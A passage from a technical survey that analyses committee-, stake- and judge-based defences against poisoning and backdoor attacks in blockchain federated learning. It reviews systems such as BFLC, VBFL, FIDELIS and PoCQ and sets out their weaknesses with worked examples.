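To support these experiments, they show that detecting a backdoor in a model is NP-hard, because a method that worked on every model could also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known fast general algorithm. This worst-case result leaves open whether the backdoors that attackers actually plant are hard to find, and whether a defence could prevent a backdoor without detecting it. They also argue that gradient-based methods are unlikely to find a backdoor confined to extremely rare inputs. Under mild conditions, they show, a model is open to backdoors if small changes to its inputs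 can fool it. This suggests that no defence will remove backdoors entirely until researchers can stop such changes from fooling models.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves stronger results about an attacker who trains the whole model. Using a digital signature scheme, the attacker can add a backdoor to any model, and nobody can detect the backdoor just by querying the model. For some training methods that use randomly chosen features, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers, and can otherwise run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data.

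Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. The results do not apply directly to a committee that checks updates, because a participant in federated learning controls one update among many, and the validators can usually inspect that update's numbers as well as query the model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and recover the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. The defender could then block new triggers as well as known ones. But the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, and the proof does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights,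 as a malicious participant can.

### Why a committee has the same detection limit as a server

If an honest committee and an honest server apply the same test to the same updates, they will reach the same result, so any poisoned update that gets past the server will also get past the committee.

A standard result in statistics extends this to every possible test. Let P be the distribution of the evidence when a given participant is honest, and Q the distribution when it is an attacker. For any rule that accepts or rejects the participant's update on this evidence,

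$$\Pr_Q(\text{reject}) - \Pr_P(\text{reject}) \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If it is 0.4, a rule that rejects 70% of poisoned updates must also reject at least 30% of honest ones. A majority vote is also a rule for accepting or rejecting updates based on evidence, so the limit applies to a committee of any size.

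Voting reduces errors if validators make them independently. If each of three validators has a 30% chance of missing an attack, a majority will miss it 21.6% of the time. But validators who run the same test on the same updates all miss the same attacks, so the chance that a majority misses one stays at 30%. A committee may do worse than a single server, because some of its members may be dishonest or, as in Biscotti, see only part of the evidence.

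Judges can improve on this limit only with more evidence, such as labelled test data. Fang and colleagues tried rejecting updates that increased the combined model's loss on such data. This worked well against their attack on the trimmed mean but not against their attack on Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later found a flaw in this test, which compares the combined model with and without each update. A robust aggregation rule already leaves out extreme updates, so removing one of them hardly changes the result. All updates then get similar scores, and some extreme ones pass. On MNIST, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack on this defence reduced accuracy from 96.1% to about 12%.

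### Hiding updates until everyone has committed

A protocol can also make it harder for attackers to imitate honest updates. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, argue that attacks such as Min-Max require seeing the whole round, which a committee-based system need not let anyone do. In their protocol, participants commit to their updates before anyone discloses one, so an attacker cannot wait to see the honest updates and then choose its own to fit among them.

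This removes an advantage that some ledgers give attackers. With a central server, participants normally see only the combined model. Olapojoye, Salman and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedECPA* that every participant in an open blockchain can see the others' updates and infer how many participants there are, which helps with attacks such as model replacement.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured how much less damage attackers do when they cannot see the honest updates. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy are lost to attacks tailored to each rule. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from 3,400 people, each treated as one participant, so its data are strongly non-IID.

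| Data and model | Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss if attackers see honest updates | Loss if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 36.8 | 35.3 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Krum | 59.6% | 49.1 | 32.2 |
| FEMNIST | Multi-Krum | 86.6% | 78.8 | 57.1 |
| FEMNIST | Krum | 69.3% | 30.0 | 2.9 |

On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, hiding the honest updates barely helps, because everyone's data come from the same distribution and the attackers can estimate those updates from their own data. On FEMNIST, the attackers' data are a poorer guide, so hiding the updates almost eliminates the damage under Krum, but Multi-Krum still loses 57.1 points. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, however, attackers with partial knowledge did nearly as much damage to Krum as those with full knowledge, even though the data were also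 non-IID.

Newer attacks rely less on seeing others' updates or coordinating with other participants. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises earlier attacks for coordinating only within a round, and instead keeps malicious updates consistent across rounds. *XFED* (2026) proposes an attack in which the malicious participants do not collude. A commitment protocol does not stop either kind of attacker from choosing a harmful update in advance.

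Defences have also improved, though often against a narrow set of attacks. Olapojoye and colleagues reject updates whose values fall outside a range based on the middle half of all submissions. On MNIST under attack, they report 98% accuracy when data is similarly distributed across participants and 89% when it is non-IID, where Multi-Krum did much worse. But they designed this defence for attackers who enlarge their updates, who are easier to spot than those who stay within the range of honest updates. *EnCAgg* (2026) uses clustering against attackers who change their behaviour during training. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduced an attack that lowered accuracy by 8 to 10% more than earlier attacks, and warned against regarding existing defences as secure.

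## BFLC, VBFL and stake voting: validators with their own test data

Participants in federated learning already hold labelled data, so a validator can test a submitted model's accuracy on its own examples. Accuracy is closer to what the group wants than the distances that Multi-Krum measures. But the result depends on those examples, which come from the validator's own patients, customers or users.

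### BFLC: a committee that elects the next one

Li and colleagues built this test into BFLC, their system that stores whole updates on the chain. In each round, some of the active devices form a committee and the others train. Each committee member tests every submitted update on its own data and reports the accuracy. The update's score is the median of the reported accuracies. If five members report 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.05, the score is 0.89, so one hostile member cannot get a good update rejected. Updates that score high enough go onto the chain, although Li and colleagues do not specify the minimum score. Once the chain holds a set number of updates, the committee combines them into the next model.

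Committee members do not train while they serve, and they cannot serve twice in a row, so the test data changes every round. Li and colleagues compare this to cross-validation, where researchers hold back each part of a dataset in turn for testing. The comparison is loose, because the shared model has already learned from the members' data in earlier rounds.

The next committee comes from the devices whose updates passed. Choosing members at random brings in varied data but also lets in attackers who have behaved well so far. Choosing the highest scorers makes an attack harder, though Li and colleagues admit that it may leave some kinds of data unrepresented. A third option weighs scores together with factors such as connection speed.

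Li and colleagues argue that an honest majority on the first committee is enough to keep attackers off all later ones, because a poisoned update needs approval from more than half the committee, and the previous committee determines who gets a seat. This reasoning fails if attackers train honestly until they hold a majority of the seats. Li and colleagues calculated the chance of that for 1,000 active nodes and found it negligible unless about half of the nodes are hostile.

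As in Biscotti, smaller committees are easier to capture. Li and colleagues' attack experiment had 90 active devices and 18 committee seats. If 27 of the devices are hostile and seats are assigned at random, attackers get at least ten seats in about 1.1% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, there is about a two in three chance of this happening at least once.

One such round can be enough for attackers to keep control, because the committee's scores determine who sits on the next committee. Suppose the same 90 devices stay active and the highest scorers win the seats. Ten hostile members can give top scores to the 17 attackers who are training, and those 17 then take 17 of the next 18 seats. They can elect the original ten again in the following round, so the attackers keep their majority indefinitely with only 30% of the devices. In Biscotti, a captured committee lasts one round because its votes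 do not affect the next draw. Li and colleagues note that the group can return to an earlier model stored on the chain, but someone outside the committee would first have to notice the attack.

BFLC was tested on FEMNIST with 900 simulated devices. Without attackers, it reached 89.3% to 90.0% accuracy, depending on how many devices were active, compared with 90.0% to 90.4% for ordinary federated learning. In the attack, hostile devices added random noise to their updates, and hostile committee members gave those updates scores of 90% to 100%. BFLC withstood a much larger share of attackers than plain averaging or the coordinate-wise median did. But random noise is a crude attack, and the attackers did not first train honestly to win committee seats.

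Li and colleagues estimated the cost of consensus by counting operations. If P devices train and Q serve on the committee, the committee performs P × Q checks, while a system in which every device broadcasts to every other needs (P + Q)² operations. With 72 trainers and 18 committee members, the counts are 1,296 and 8,100. They ran a real blockchain platform but did not report how long anything took. Jin, Hu and colleagues, in *Lightweight Blockchain-empowered Secure and Efficient Federated Edge Learning*, point out that using clients as judges also adds communication and depends on which clients are online.

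### VBFL: comparing a model with the validator's own

*Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) describes VBFL, a system in which every device takes a new role each round. Workers train models, validators vote on them, and miners collect the votes into blocks.

Chen and colleagues first had validators compare each worker's model with the previous shared model, expecting only poisoned models to lose much accuracy. However, honest models also lost accuracy sharply after training on one device's data, so the test could not separate the two. In the final version, the validator trains the shared model on its own data for one epoch (a single pass over the data) and uses the result as its yardstick:

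$$d = A_v(L_v) - A_v(L_w)$$

Here A_v is accuracy on the validator's test set, L_v is the validator's model and L_w is the worker's. The validator votes against the worker if d is more than 0.08. If its own model scores 0.85, it votes for a worker's model that scores 0.80 and against one that scores 0.70. An update enters the shared model unless the votes against it outnumber the votes for it. A worker that fails six rounds in a row goes on a blacklist.

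Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.08 after looking at a 30-round run in which they knew who the attackers were. They acknowledge that real validators could not do this, and suggest that validators might learn one from their own past training.

A device's stake in VBFL is the sum of its past rewards, and each round the group adopts the block of the miner with the most stake. A worker whose update passes earns one unit for each training example in each epoch. In the experiments, each device had 3,000 images and trained for five epochs, so an accepted update earned 15,000 units. A validator that checked the signatures on twelve updates and voted on all of them earned 24 units, whether its votes were right or wrong. Validators therefore earn nothing extra for testing carefully. Workers also calculate their own rewards, and other devices cannot see how much data they hold, so a worker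 with 3,000 images could claim 30,000 and earn ten times as much stake.

LBFL, which Qiao and colleagues published in 2024, also relies on these self-reported figures. According to Abed and colleagues, committee members retrain each submitted model for one epoch on a small set of local data and send their votes to a single miner, which reduces communication. But a worker's contribution score also depends on the amount of data and the number of epochs the worker reports.

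Chen and colleagues tested VBFL on MNIST with 20 devices, three of them hostile. Each round had twelve workers, five validators and three miners, and the attackers added random noise to their models. VBFL reached 87% accuracy, while ordinary federated learning reached about 12%, little better than guessing one of ten digits. VBFL still ended about ten percentage points below the runs without attackers. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the model never properly learning the attackers' share of the training data. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the honest devices held 51,000 images with much the same mix of digits. The validators may also have rejected honest updates or let some noise through.

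In another test, hostile validators reversed their votes, with almost no effect on accuracy. But if roles are assigned at random, all three attackers are among the five validators in fewer than 1% of rounds, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of a hostile majority. Every device also had the complete MNIST test set, so all the validators had the same representative data.

Chen and colleagues emulated consensus on one virtual machine. They assumed that all signatures were valid and let miners wait for one another's blocks without a time limit. No attacker's block won in three runs. When they let miners compete on computing speed, attackers won six rounds in one run and ten in another. These experiments do not measure the resources consensus would need on a real network.

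### Stake voting: one verdict on the combined model

In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), participants vote on the combined model instead of on each update, and those on the losing side forfeit tokens. In the experiments, 50 clients start with 64 tokens each. Every round, five randomly chosen proposers train the model and upload their updates, which the system averages. The other 45 clients, the voters, download the combined model and test it on private data.

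A voter accepts the model if its score is at least 95% of the score the voter measured in the previous round. The model replaces the old one if more voters accept it than reject it. Otherwise, the group discards it, and every proposer loses a fixed stake to a pool that the next successful proposers share. Voters in the minority lose their stakes to the majority. This confiscation is called slashing. A client that cannot cover its stake must leave permanently.

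Testing one combined model takes less work than testing five updates, but the voters cannot tell which proposer spoiled it. Honest proposers therefore lose their stakes along with the attacker. If 20 of the 50 clients are attackers, an honest proposer shares its round with at least one of them 89% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that large stakes could drive out honest proposers sooner when there were many attackers.

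The 5% tolerance also allows a slow decline. A model that loses 4% of its accuracy each round would pass every time. Ten such rounds would reduce accuracy from 97% to about 64%, unless honest rounds repaired the damage.

Dong and colleagues tested the system on predicting defaults on Lending Club loans and on recognising ten diseases in chest X-rays from the ChestX-ray14 dataset. The attackers trained on wrong labels while keeping their models close to the shared one. The table gives accuracy for the loans and the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) for the X-rays.

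| Hostile clients | Loans, no defence | Loans, stake voting | X-rays, no defence | X-rays, stake voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Without attackers, ordinary federated learning scored 0.975 on the loans and 0.695 on the X-rays, so stake voting prevented most of the damage. However, the hostile clients in these runs submitted poisoned updates but voted honestly. Dong and colleagues did not compare the system with a central server that ran the same accuracy test, so the results do not show how much the blockchain or the stakes contributed.

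Each update to the loan model took 587 KB, and the updates from all 50 clients took 28.66 MB. Dong and colleagues used a private Ethereum blockchain and did not report the time per round or the transaction fees that a public chain would charge. They acknowledge that mining and voting require extra computation and large models would be hard to combine on a chain.

### When it pays to vote with the majority

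Slashing rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, even if their own test results support the opposite vote. Suppose five voters each stake 8 tokens, and one of them, a hospital, finds that the new model does worse on its patients. The table shows what the hospital gains or loses.

| Other four votes | Hospital accepts | Hospital rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 accept, 1 rejects | +2 | −8 |
| 1 accepts, 3 reject | −8 | +2 |

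If the hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that three of the others will accept and a 20% chance that three will reject, an honest vote to reject has an expected payoff of 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × 2 = −6 tokens. A vote to accept has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−8) = 0. The hospital does better by accepting a model that failed its own test whenever it thinks acceptance is more likely than rejection.

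Voters with typical data can predict the others' votes well from their own test results, so voting honestly is usually in their interest, but a voter with unusual data loses tokens by doing so. Voters who expect everyone to accept can also skip the test and accept every model. If they all do this, nobody loses tokens, whereas a lone voter who tested a poisoned model and rejected it would lose 8.

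Dong and colleagues offer a proof that malicious voters have no reason to vote dishonestly. They suppose that a share r of the voters is malicious and votes together against everyone else. If r is below one half, each malicious voter loses its stake γ. If r is above one half, each gains an equal share of the honest voters' stakes. Averaging over all values of r gives an expected return of

$$\int_0^{0.5} -\gamma\,dr + \int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma\,dr = (\ln 2 - 1)\,\gamma \approx -0.31\,\gamma$$

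With a stake of 8 tokens, a malicious voter would lose about 2.5 tokens per vote on average, so Dong and colleagues conclude that a rational one would vote honestly.

This calculation treats every malicious share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, although the paper assumes elsewhere that attackers are a minority. Using that assumption here would only make dishonest voting look worse. More seriously, the proof assumes that all honest voters vote the same way, so it leaves out honest voters whose data leads to a different result. It also counts only gains and losses in tokens, but a competitor might be willing to spend 64 tokens to ruin the model.

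Dong and colleagues also simulated malicious voters with all proposers honest, and the malicious voters ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. An honest voter who kept disagreeing with the majority would lose tokens under the same rule.

### When the test data does not represent the task

All these systems assume that most validators have data that represents the whole task. Suppose that 95% of a validator's patients have a common disease and 5% have a rare one. After one epoch, the validator's own model correctly diagnoses 90% of the common cases and 20% of the rare ones, so its overall accuracy is 86.5%. Another hospital treats mostly the rare disease, and its model gets 78% of the common cases and 80% of the rare ones right. On the validator's patients, the hospital's model scores 78.1%, which is 8.4 percentage points lower, so the validator rejects it under VBFL's rule. If the validator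 tested the same two models on equal numbers of patients with each disease, its own would score 55% and the hospital's 79%, and it would accept the hospital's model.

Adding more validators does not help if most of them see mainly the common disease. In BFLC, choosing the highest scorers for the next committee can worsen the problem, because the unusual hospital loses both its influence on the model and its chance of joining the committee. Later committees may then have even less data on the rare disease. Under stake voting, the hospital's update is more likely to be accepted because voters see only the average of five updates, but the hospital risks its tokens whenever it votes honestly.

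The experiments barely tested this assumption. Chen and colleagues gave every validator the same test data, and Dong and colleagues used non-IID X-rays but chose ten common diseases so that every client could have examples of each. BFLC did well on non-IID handwriting, but Li and colleagues did not report how often it rejected honest updates. When Abed and colleagues ran VBFL and LBFL on non-IID medical images in 2026, VBFL excluded about a third of the honest participants and LBFL excluded about half. A participant that loses a vote cannot check the result, because the validators' test data is private.

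Private test data also has an advantage. Dong and colleagues argue that attackers will find it hard to keep fooling randomly chosen voters whose data they cannot see. That may hold for attacks that lower accuracy, but an attacker can plant a backdoor without knowing the test data. If no validator has an example that triggers the backdoor, the poisoned update passes.

Even a few such examples would make little difference. If 5 of a validator's 1,000 test images trigger the backdoor and the model gets them all wrong, accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. VBFL tolerates a gap of 8 points, and stake voting tolerates a fall of nearly 5 points from 97%. None of the experiments by Li, Chen, Dong and their colleagues included a backdoor.

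## FIDELIS: electing a model to judge the updates

Validators with private test data may disagree because their data differ, and a participant they reject cannot check the result. *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by giving everyone the same public test images and the same automatic test. The participants elect a "judge", a small model trained to recognise abnormal updates. Every participant then runs the judge on every update and votes according to its output.

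In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) had a trusted third party use a public dataset to train a model similar to FIDELIS's judge. They suggested that future research might remove the third party, and FIDELIS replaces it with a vote.

### Learning what honest training looks like

To have a model trained, an applicant supplies a starting model, a public dataset suited to the task and an untrained isolation forest, which will judge the updates once trained. Each client sets aside part of the dataset for testing and trains the starting model on the rest, as an honest participant would. For each batch of images, the client records nine statistics of the gradient: its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, range, skewness, kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) and two measures of overall size, the L1 and L2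 norms.

In the experiments, one pass over about 4,300 training images in batches of eight would give roughly 540 values of each statistic. The client summarizes each series by its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and range. With nine statistics, this gives 45 numbers for each simulated training run. The client repeats the simulation until it has enough examples, then trains the forest on them. All these runs are honest, so the judge learns only what normal training looks like.

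An isolation forest consists of many trees, each of which cuts the data at random until every point stands alone. Each cut picks one statistic and a random value between the smallest and largest remaining. Take the values 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15 and −3.22. The first cut falls somewhere between −3.22 and 0.15, and with 98.5% probability it lands below 0.10 and isolates −3.22 immediately. Isolating 0.11 then takes at least two more cuts, one on each side. The forest turns this difference into a score:

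$$s(x) = 2^{-E(h(x))/c(m)}$$

Here h(x) is the number of cuts needed to isolate the point x, E denotes the average over all trees, and c(m) is the expected number of cuts for m points. For 256 points, c is about 10.2. A point that takes 4 cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. By default, the widely used software library scikit-learn treats points that score above 0.5 as anomalies. Carney and colleagues do not state their threshold.

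To test an update, a client loads the submitted model, runs the public test images through it and computes the gradients without applying them. It then feeds the 45 resulting numbers to the judge, which outputs 1 for normal or −1 for anomalous. If the model has learned to label dogs as cats, correctly labelled images of dogs should produce unusually large gradients. A backdoored model that behaves normally on clean images would probably produce normal gradients and pass.

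The forest also tends to miss updates that are extreme in only one respect. All its cuts lie within the range of the honest simulations, so a value far outside that range follows the same path as the most extreme honest value. An update usually has to be abnormal on several of the 45 statistics to get a high score. However, the judge never compares updates with one another, so attackers cannot make their updates look normal by sending similar ones, as they can under Krum.

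### The election

Each client submits its own judge. The clients all use the same public data and starting model, so judges from honest clients differ mainly because of random choices during training. Every client tests every judge on the public test images, which are clean, and votes 1 if the judge outputs "normal" and 0 if it doesn't. The judge with the most votes is used until training ends.

The clients encrypt their votes with ElGamal, a scheme that lets anyone add up encrypted votes without reading them, and jointly decrypt only the totals. This keeps attackers from seeing the other votes before casting their own. But Carney and colleagues describe no proof that each encrypted vote is 0 or 1. Elections of this kind normally require one, because a voter could otherwise encrypt the number 1,000 and add 1,000 votes to a total.

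A more basic weakness is that the election never tests whether a judge rejects poisoned updates. A judge that outputs "normal" for everything passes. Suppose that 25 of 100 clients are hostile, that all the honest judges pass too, and that the attackers vote only for a poisoned judge of their own:

| Judge | Votes from 75 honest clients | Votes from 25 attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any honest judge | 75 | 0 | 75 |
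| Poisoned judge | 75 | 25 | 100 |

A single attacker could win this election by 100 votes to 99. The attacker could also make the poisoned judge less noticeable by training it on both honest and mislabelled runs, so that it treats both as normal.

Carney and colleagues assume that all clients follow the protocol, which may rule out voting of this kind. If it does, the poisoned judge would tie with the honest ones, and Carney and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties. They name poisoning the judge as one of the attackers' two goals, but none of their experiments includes a poisoned judge.

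Clients could improve the election by mislabelling some of the public images, training a model on them and requiring each judge to flag that model. They could also agree on the random choices in advance and recompute the judge themselves. Everyone should then get the same forest, apart from small rounding differences, so an altered one would stand out.

### What the vote on updates adds

Once the group has a judge, each client runs all the updates through it and publishes a signed list of votes. An update needs more than 50% of the votes to enter the shared model, which is a weighted average of the accepted updates.

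Honest clients apply the same judge to the same images, so they should all reach the same verdict. With 75 honest clients out of 100, every update gets either at least 75 votes or at most 25, whatever the attackers do. The vote prevents a dishonest minority from changing the judge's verdict or lying about the count, but it cannot correct the judge's mistakes, because all the honest clients share them.

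A central server running the same judge would accept the same updates, and any client could check the server's result by repeating the test on the public images. With FIDELIS, clients who find a false result don't have to rely on the server to correct it.

Public tests also help attackers, who can run the judge on a poisoned update before submitting it and keep adjusting the update until it passes. Raza and colleagues assumed that attackers could use their detector this way, but tested it only against attacks designed without knowledge of it. They also acknowledge that their detector would miss small amounts of poison, which could add up to serious damage if many attackers colluded.

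### Tests on cats and dogs

Carney and colleagues tested FIDELIS with 50, 100 and 150 clients on telling cats from dogs. The shared model was ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that had already had general training. The public dataset came from the Oxford-IIIT Pet collection, cut down to about 4,800 images, half of cats and half of dogs. The clients' images came from a separate collection of about 25,000.

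Each attacker mislabelled 35% of its images by labelling dogs as cats. Every client held 400 images of each animal, so this would mean an attacker mislabelled 280 of its 400 dogs. With 25% of the clients hostile, the judge caught around 95% to 100% of the poisoned updates when training ran for six epochs or more, apart from a drop at epoch 5. However, according to the description of the setup, all experiments ran for five epochs, with the clients' models combined after each one. Carney and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

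A second test varied the share of attackers from 5% to 45%. The shared model's accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% of clients attacking, and the paper claims robustness only up to that level. If this test did stop after five epochs, it ended at the point where detection dropped.

The paper does not report the model's accuracy without the judge, so the 98% does not show how much damage the judge prevented. The task was easy for a model that had already learned to recognise many kinds of animals. Even with 35% of clients hostile, only about a quarter of the dog labels would have been wrong, and plain averaging might have coped with that. Both tests used only label flipping, which was also too weak to harm Krum in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

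### How many honest updates the judge rejects

The judge's high recall (the share of poisoned updates it rejected) came at the expense of honest participants. Carney and colleagues do not report precision, but they give an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

F1 mostly stayed between 70% and 75%. Taking poisoned updates as the positive class, a recall of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.725 give a precision of about 0.58. With 100 clients, 25 of them hostile, the judge's verdicts would be roughly as follows:

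| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned updates | 24 | 1 |
| Honest updates | 18 | 57 |

Carney and colleagues do not give these counts, which are calculated from their published ranges. Other values within those ranges give 15 to 21 rejected honest updates. At the highest F1 they report, 90%, the number would be about 5. Treating honest updates as the positive class does not fit the results, because a recall of at least 95% would then put F1 above 83%.

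Losing 18 honest updates did little harm in this experiment because the clients had similar data. Each client had equal numbers of cat and dog images, and many images went to more than one client. With 150 clients, only about 50 of each client's 800 images were unique to it, and the rest came from a shared pool.

In a group with more varied data, the effect would depend on which honest updates the judge rejects. If its errors are random, each honest client has its update rejected in about one round in four. But if the judge misclassifies unusual data as poisoned, it may reject the same clients in every round, because the group never replaces the judge, and a hospital that treats a rare disease would then contribute nothing.

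Raza and colleagues warn that their method does not suit tasks where new kinds of data keep appearing, such as detecting rare diseases. Their detector measures the percentage of public test inputs on which a submitted model behaves abnormally. In one test on heartbeat recordings, the limit was 25%. An honest device with half the usual number of examples of one type of heartbeat reached 22.1%, so even this modest difference in data brought it close to rejection.

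### Trust and cost

FIDELIS removes the central server but still depends on the applicant, who chooses the public dataset and the starting model. If the dataset is unrepresentative, every honest client will train a judge with the same bias, and the election cannot remove that bias. Carney and colleagues criticise an earlier system by Yang and colleagues because its public dataset may be unrepresentative or poisoned, but they only assume that their own dataset is clean and that nobody can modify it.

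The judge may also become outdated. Each simulation begins with the initial model, but gradients usually shrink as a model improves, so honest updates late in training may no longer resemble the simulated ones. Carney and colleagues do not test whether this causes false rejections.

FIDELIS assumes that attackers are a minority of the clients, which is enough for the vote on updates. The paper does not name the consensus protocol that maintains the ledger. If all the clients ran a protocol such as Castro and Liskov's and 35% of them were hostile, they would exceed its limit of one-third.

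Clients also give up some privacy, because everyone needs the complete updates to test them. FIDELIS has no equivalent of Biscotti's noise or secret shares, so any participant can search another client's update for traces of that client's data.

Carney and colleagues measured only the time needed to create the judge, for 25 to 200 clients. This time grew in proportion to the number of clients, and most of it was spent training the image model in the simulations. They did not measure the overhead of running the blockchain or testing the updates, which could be much greater. ResNet-18 with two output classes has about 11.2 million parameters, so an update takes about 45 MB, and 100 clients would add 4.5 GB to the ledger every round.

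Each of those clients would also have to test 100 models on about 480 public images, which takes about 48,000 single-image gradient computations per round. Training its own model takes 800, so checking the updates would take about 60 times as much computation as training. Carney and colleagues suggest that smaller groups of clients could do the checking. That would reduce the computation but bring back the risk of attackers taking over the committee.

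## PoCQ: votes published with their evidence

In FIDELIS, anyone can check a verdict, but only because every client tests every update. Proof of Contribution Quality (PoCQ), which Abed and colleagues describe in a 2026 preprint, has a small committee vote on each update instead. The ledger holds enough of the evidence for other participants to recompute part of each vote. PoCQ needs no test data because it compares updates with one another, as Biscotti does. PoCQ compares their size and direction.

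### Committing before anyone looks

Each round has a commit phase and a reveal phase. Each participant trains the model and publishes a signed commitment, which contains a hash of its update and the norm of each layer of the update (the square root of the sum of the layer's squared values). Participants then reveal their updates to the validators, who can check each file against its commitment.

An earlier version of PoCQ did not separate the two phases. Participants signed a hash but sent it together with the update, so an attacker serving as a validator could read other updates before submitting its own.

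*DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes committing and revealing as a common remedy for a different problem, that of validators copying each other's results to avoid the work. Validators commit to hashes of their results and disclose the results only after the group has agreed on one hash.

The hash of the previous block decides which validators test which updates. In the earlier version, participants formed their own committees by accepting invitations from other nodes, so an attacker could have accepted invitations only from its accomplices. Abed and colleagues now claim that no node can influence who audits it.

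That claim is too strong if whoever builds the block can vary its contents. In *Don't Mine, Wait in Line*, Ahmed (2018) explains that the builder can try many versions of a block and publish the one whose hash suits it best, which is known as grinding. Suppose that four of 20 nodes are hostile and that five validators, drawn from the other 19 nodes, test each update. The committee testing a given attacker's update then has a hostile majority with a probability of about 1%. A hostile builder would need to try about 97 versions on average to get such a committee, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. In the earlier version of PoCQ, each block contained a timestamp, and changing it slightly would have produced a new hash. Biscotti's committees also depend on the last block's hash, so they have the same weakness.

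### One update through both tests

A validator receives several updates and tests them by comparing them with one another. The first test compares the norm of each layer in an update with the usual norm for that layer. The second compares the direction of the whole update with the median direction.

Suppose that a model has two layers with two parameters each, and that a validator's reference consists of three updates:

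| Update | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| B | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.45, 1.08 |
| C | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.58, 0.94 |

The median norms are 0.50 and 1.00. Taking the median of each parameter gives the reference m = (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8).

Now a hospital submits u = (0.4, 0.3, 0.8, 0.6). Its layers have norms of √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.50 and √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.00. If the group accepts anything between half and twice the median, the update passes the first test. For the second test, the validator computes the cosine of the angle between u and m:

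$$\cos(u, m) = \frac{u \cdot m}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert m \rVert} = \frac{1.20}{1.25} = 0.96$$

A cosine of 1 means two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. If the group requires a positive cosine, the update passes this test too, and the validator votes to accept it.

The next table shows three ways to poison the model. The first attacker adds noise of +3 and −3 to the second layer of u, the second attacker reverses every sign in u, and the third subtracts 0.05 from every value of the reference.

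| Poisoned update | Norms | Cosine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 3.8, −2.4 | 0.50, 4.49 | 0.12 | Fails the norm test |
| −0.4, −0.3, −0.8, −0.6 | 0.50, 1.00 | −0.96 | Fails the direction test |
| 0.25, 0.35, 0.55, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.93 | 0.999 | Passes both |

The two tests complement each other in the same way in the experiments of Abed and colleagues. When attackers added random noise, validators raised 5.28 flags per round for unusual norms and none for direction. When attackers reversed the signs of their updates, validators raised 0.36 flags per round for norms and 6.20 for direction. The norm test alone would have missed most of the second attack, because reversing an update's signs doesn't change its norm.

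### Which votes others can check

The committee assignments and the norms in the commitments are public, so anyone can look up which updates a validator held, compute the median norms and repeat the first test. If validator V votes to reject the hospital's update because its norms are too large, anyone can see from the ledger that the norms are 0.50 and 1.00, the same as the medians, and that V signed the false vote.

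This is a better basis for punishment than disagreement with the majority. The earlier version of PoCQ lowered the reputation of any validator that voted against the final decision. Like slashing in stake voting, that rule penalises honest dissent and leaves a hostile majority unpunished. In the current version, the evidence against a validator doesn't depend on how many others vote the same way.

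A lie about direction is harder to expose because the cosine depends on the complete updates, which are not on the ledger. Somebody has to obtain the files and repeat the calculation. Only a rejected worker may challenge a vote. Honest workers can therefore contest false rejections, but when a validator falsely accepts an accomplice's update, the accomplice has no reason to challenge the vote and nobody else may. Abed and colleagues tested validators who falsely reject honest updates but report no test of validators who falsely accept poisoned ones.

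Under PoCQ, the group permanently expels a participant if the ledger proves a violation, such as a false vote or a copied commitment. An unusual update may come from an attacker or from a hospital with rare patients, so repeated failures lead only to a temporary suspension.

The earlier version banned participants permanently on statistical evidence alone, while the current rule gives an honest participant a way to return. In the earlier version, everyone started with a reputation of 0.5, and after the first five rounds the group expelled anyone below 0.1. Under its formulas, two unanimous rejections in a row were enough to reduce a new participant's reputation to zero.

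### Results on PathMNIST

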